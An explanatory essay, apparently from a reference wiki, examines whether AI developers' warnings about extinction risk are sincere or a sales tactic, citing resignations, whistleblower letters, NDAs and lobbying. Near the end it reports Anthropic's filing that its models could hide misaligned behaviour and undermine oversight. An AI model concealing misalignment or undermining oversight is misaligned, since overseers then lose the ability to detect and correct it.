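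In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport argues that the labs' conduct is indefensible whether or not they believe their own warnings. If they do, he says, they should stop work at once and try to make every other lab stop, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames but that it can do nothing while "less cautious" manufacturers exist.

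This is a strong moral criticism but a poor test of sincerity, because people often do things whose consequences they fear; a smoker can be terrified of cancer and still smoke. Developers who think a more reckless company would take their place if they stopped also have a reason to continue. Ford does not have that reason, because another firm's bad trucks don't make a Ford more likely to catch fire. The developers may be mistaken, but they can sincerely believe this.

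### People with less to gain

Many of those who issue warnings have little or nothing to sell, which is the simplest reply to the sceptics. Most of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts surveys worked outside the frontier labs, and in 2016 the typical respondent already saw some chance of disaster. The surveys did not publish answers under respondents' names, so answering could not have brought them fame. The 267 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" without making their names public had little fame to gain either.

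Jacob Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic when he resigned after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He told Axios that he had nothing more to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but had publicly accused that company of acting irresponsibly.

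Coxon did gain attention. He gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted his statement, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) remarked that he would have more career choices than a week earlier. He said he might become an independent commentator or work for an organisation that audits AI companies. The auditing job would fit Ng's point about people who profit from compliance. But someone who wanted only money could have waited two months, collected the shares and then resigned.

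People also voiced these fears before anyone had an AI product to sell. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) repeats the charge that talk of superintelligence distracts from the power of technology companies, but it also traces the theory to a 1965 work by the mathematician I. J. Good. The age of the idea is weaker evidence that the executives who repeat it now are sincere, because they could have adopted an old fear that is useful to them.

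The sincerity of executives is harder to judge than that of their staff because executives raise money, direct lobbying and speak for their companies. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had no product at the time, but he helped found OpenAI later that year, and the fear was useful for recruiting researchers and donors. In 2023, when OpenAI had a very successful product, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct. In September 2026 he publicly expressed alarm again. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, or changed his message to suit his audience.

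If warning of extinction reliably helped companies sell AI, more of them would do it. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. Both companies have profited from AI without such warnings. A sceptic could answer that a start-up with no other business needs dramatic claims more than Microsoft does.

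### The frominside.ai videos

In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can control advanced AI, collected video testimony from current and former researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a project called frominside.ai. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the researchers said that their fears about existential risk were sincere and not marketing. They also said that labs celebrated staff who built new models more than staff who urged caution.

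Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his extinction estimate in one of these videos. In another, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the labs were racing "kind of blindfolded". He thought nobody knew whether people would end up curing cancer, losing every job or dying.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both companies and is now chief scientist of a nonprofit called Resolution, also took part. He told Reuters that the companies' idea of pacing the frontier was "don't speed up a lot". He also thought they exaggerated how much they needed other companies to agree before slowing down. A company using its staff's fears as advertising would be unlikely to choose this message.

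The claim about who gets celebrated also counts against the theory that the stated fears are marketing, because a lab that profited from alarm should reward employees who raise it. But a lab could benefit from vague public alarm while its managers still resent an employee who objects to a particular launch. The report gives no examples of rewards or promotions, so outsiders can't check the claim.

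The videos don't establish how many researchers share these fears. Palisade Research says its mission is to prevent AI agents from permanently disempowering people, and that its director, Jeffrey Ladish, previously worked on security at Anthropic. In an earlier appeal for donations, it said it had about seven months of funding left and was building a team to explain AI's dangers through video. Palisade had little reason to look for researchers who think the danger is small, and they had little reason to volunteer for such a project. Speakers' assurances that they are sincere also prove little, since insincere speakers would say the same. The more useful evidence is that current employees criticised their industry on camera, under their own names.

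### Why developers might hide their fears

Money could influence what lab employees say about AI in either direction. The New Republic cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion in total, or roughly $11 million each. Employees with that much at stake may not want to alarm regulators or annoy the company before selling, but they also have a motive to advertise the technology's power.

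Contracts have also discouraged criticism. Until 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, a rule Kokotajlo defied. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate the company's confidentiality agreements (Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024)). They alleged that OpenAI had made workers give up their right to whistleblower rewards and could penalise those who took concerns to federal regulators (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*).

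A month before the complaint became public, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Longterm Wiki, the signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation prevented them from raising concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and no law yet covered many of AI's dangers.

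They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism, give employees an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, support a culture of open criticism, and not punish employees who went public after other ways of raising concerns had failed.

Companies have met some of these demands. OpenAI removed the ban on criticism from future contracts and released most former employees from it, and Anthropic dropped similar terms from its standard agreements, according to AIWI. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against people who report concerns in good faith and allows anonymous reports. It covers serious risks to health or safety as well as illegal conduct, which addresses part of the letter's complaint. When AIWI assessed the revised policy, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs.

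SB 53 now protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or their managers, even if nobody has broken a law. It covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing such dangers, which excludes many engineers. US senators from both parties introduced a broader bill in May 2025, and the EU's AI Act provides whistleblower protection starting in August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*.

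None of this gives employees a general right to publish what they have seen. A researcher may now be free to say that a new model frightens her, but not to describe the confidential test results that frightened her. Her warning will then sound vague, and sceptics may dismiss it as hype. Outside testers have faced similar limits. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

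### Sincerity and accuracy

Developers can be sincere and still be wrong. The day after Coxon resigned, Newport responded in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Coxon gave up his shares, which shows how strongly he believed in the danger, but if Newport is right, these companies cannot produce it.

A self-serving warning can also be true. Someone who sells fire alarms profits when people worry about fires, but a customer's wiring may still be faulty, and inspecting the wiring is the way to find out. Ng takes a similar view of AI. He lists the motives for spreading fear but admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about the effects of specific policies.

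Sincere fear can be dangerous. Coxon told Axios that people at Anthropic sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pressing ahead. Leaders who sincerely believe that only they can be trusted with the technology may be harder to stop than leaders who care only about money, who might slow down if customers or the law demanded it.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

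Public warnings are poor evidence of motive, because companies can't easily avoid suspicion. Axios observed that when labs warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, critics hear hypocrisy or marketing. If the labs said nothing, critics could accuse them of hiding the danger. Other observations would be more informative:

| Observation | If the fear is mainly a sales tactic | If the fear is mainly sincere | Evidence so far |
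|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | Staff discuss warnings as publicity | Staff express the same fears to one another | Coxon and others report more fear in private, but few documents are public |
| Lobbying | The company seeks rules that mostly burden rivals | The company accepts rules that burden itself | Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while Bores accuses OpenAI of fighting audits |
| Costly choices | Caution ends when it loses money | Caution continues at a loss | Anthropic lost military contracts but gained app users |
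| Former staff without shares | They lose interest in the danger | They keep warning | Several still warn, though some now work for safety groups |

Anthropic's dispute with the US military shows how hard it is to identify a real sacrifice. The company lost government contracts when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models, but its Claude app then reached first place in the US app charts. Axios concluded that nobody could tell whether the refusal had cost the company money overall. A clearer test would be whether a company would delay a profitable model for a long time while a rival released its own.

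As it prepared to sell shares, Anthropic warned investors in a filing that models it uses for coding, research and safety tests could hide misaligned behaviour and undermine oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026). Companies have a legal reason to list serious risks in such filings, because investors can sue over those they conceal. The filing is therefore weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic is afraid, though the warning is also unlikely to be advertising.

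Internal records would be the best evidence of whether the fears are sincere. Historians know what tobacco executives privately believed about smoking because lawsuits forced their companies to release millions of pages of documents. Similar records from AI labs could show whether executives who publicly warned of extinction expressed the same fear to one another, and what they told their lobbyists to do about the risk.
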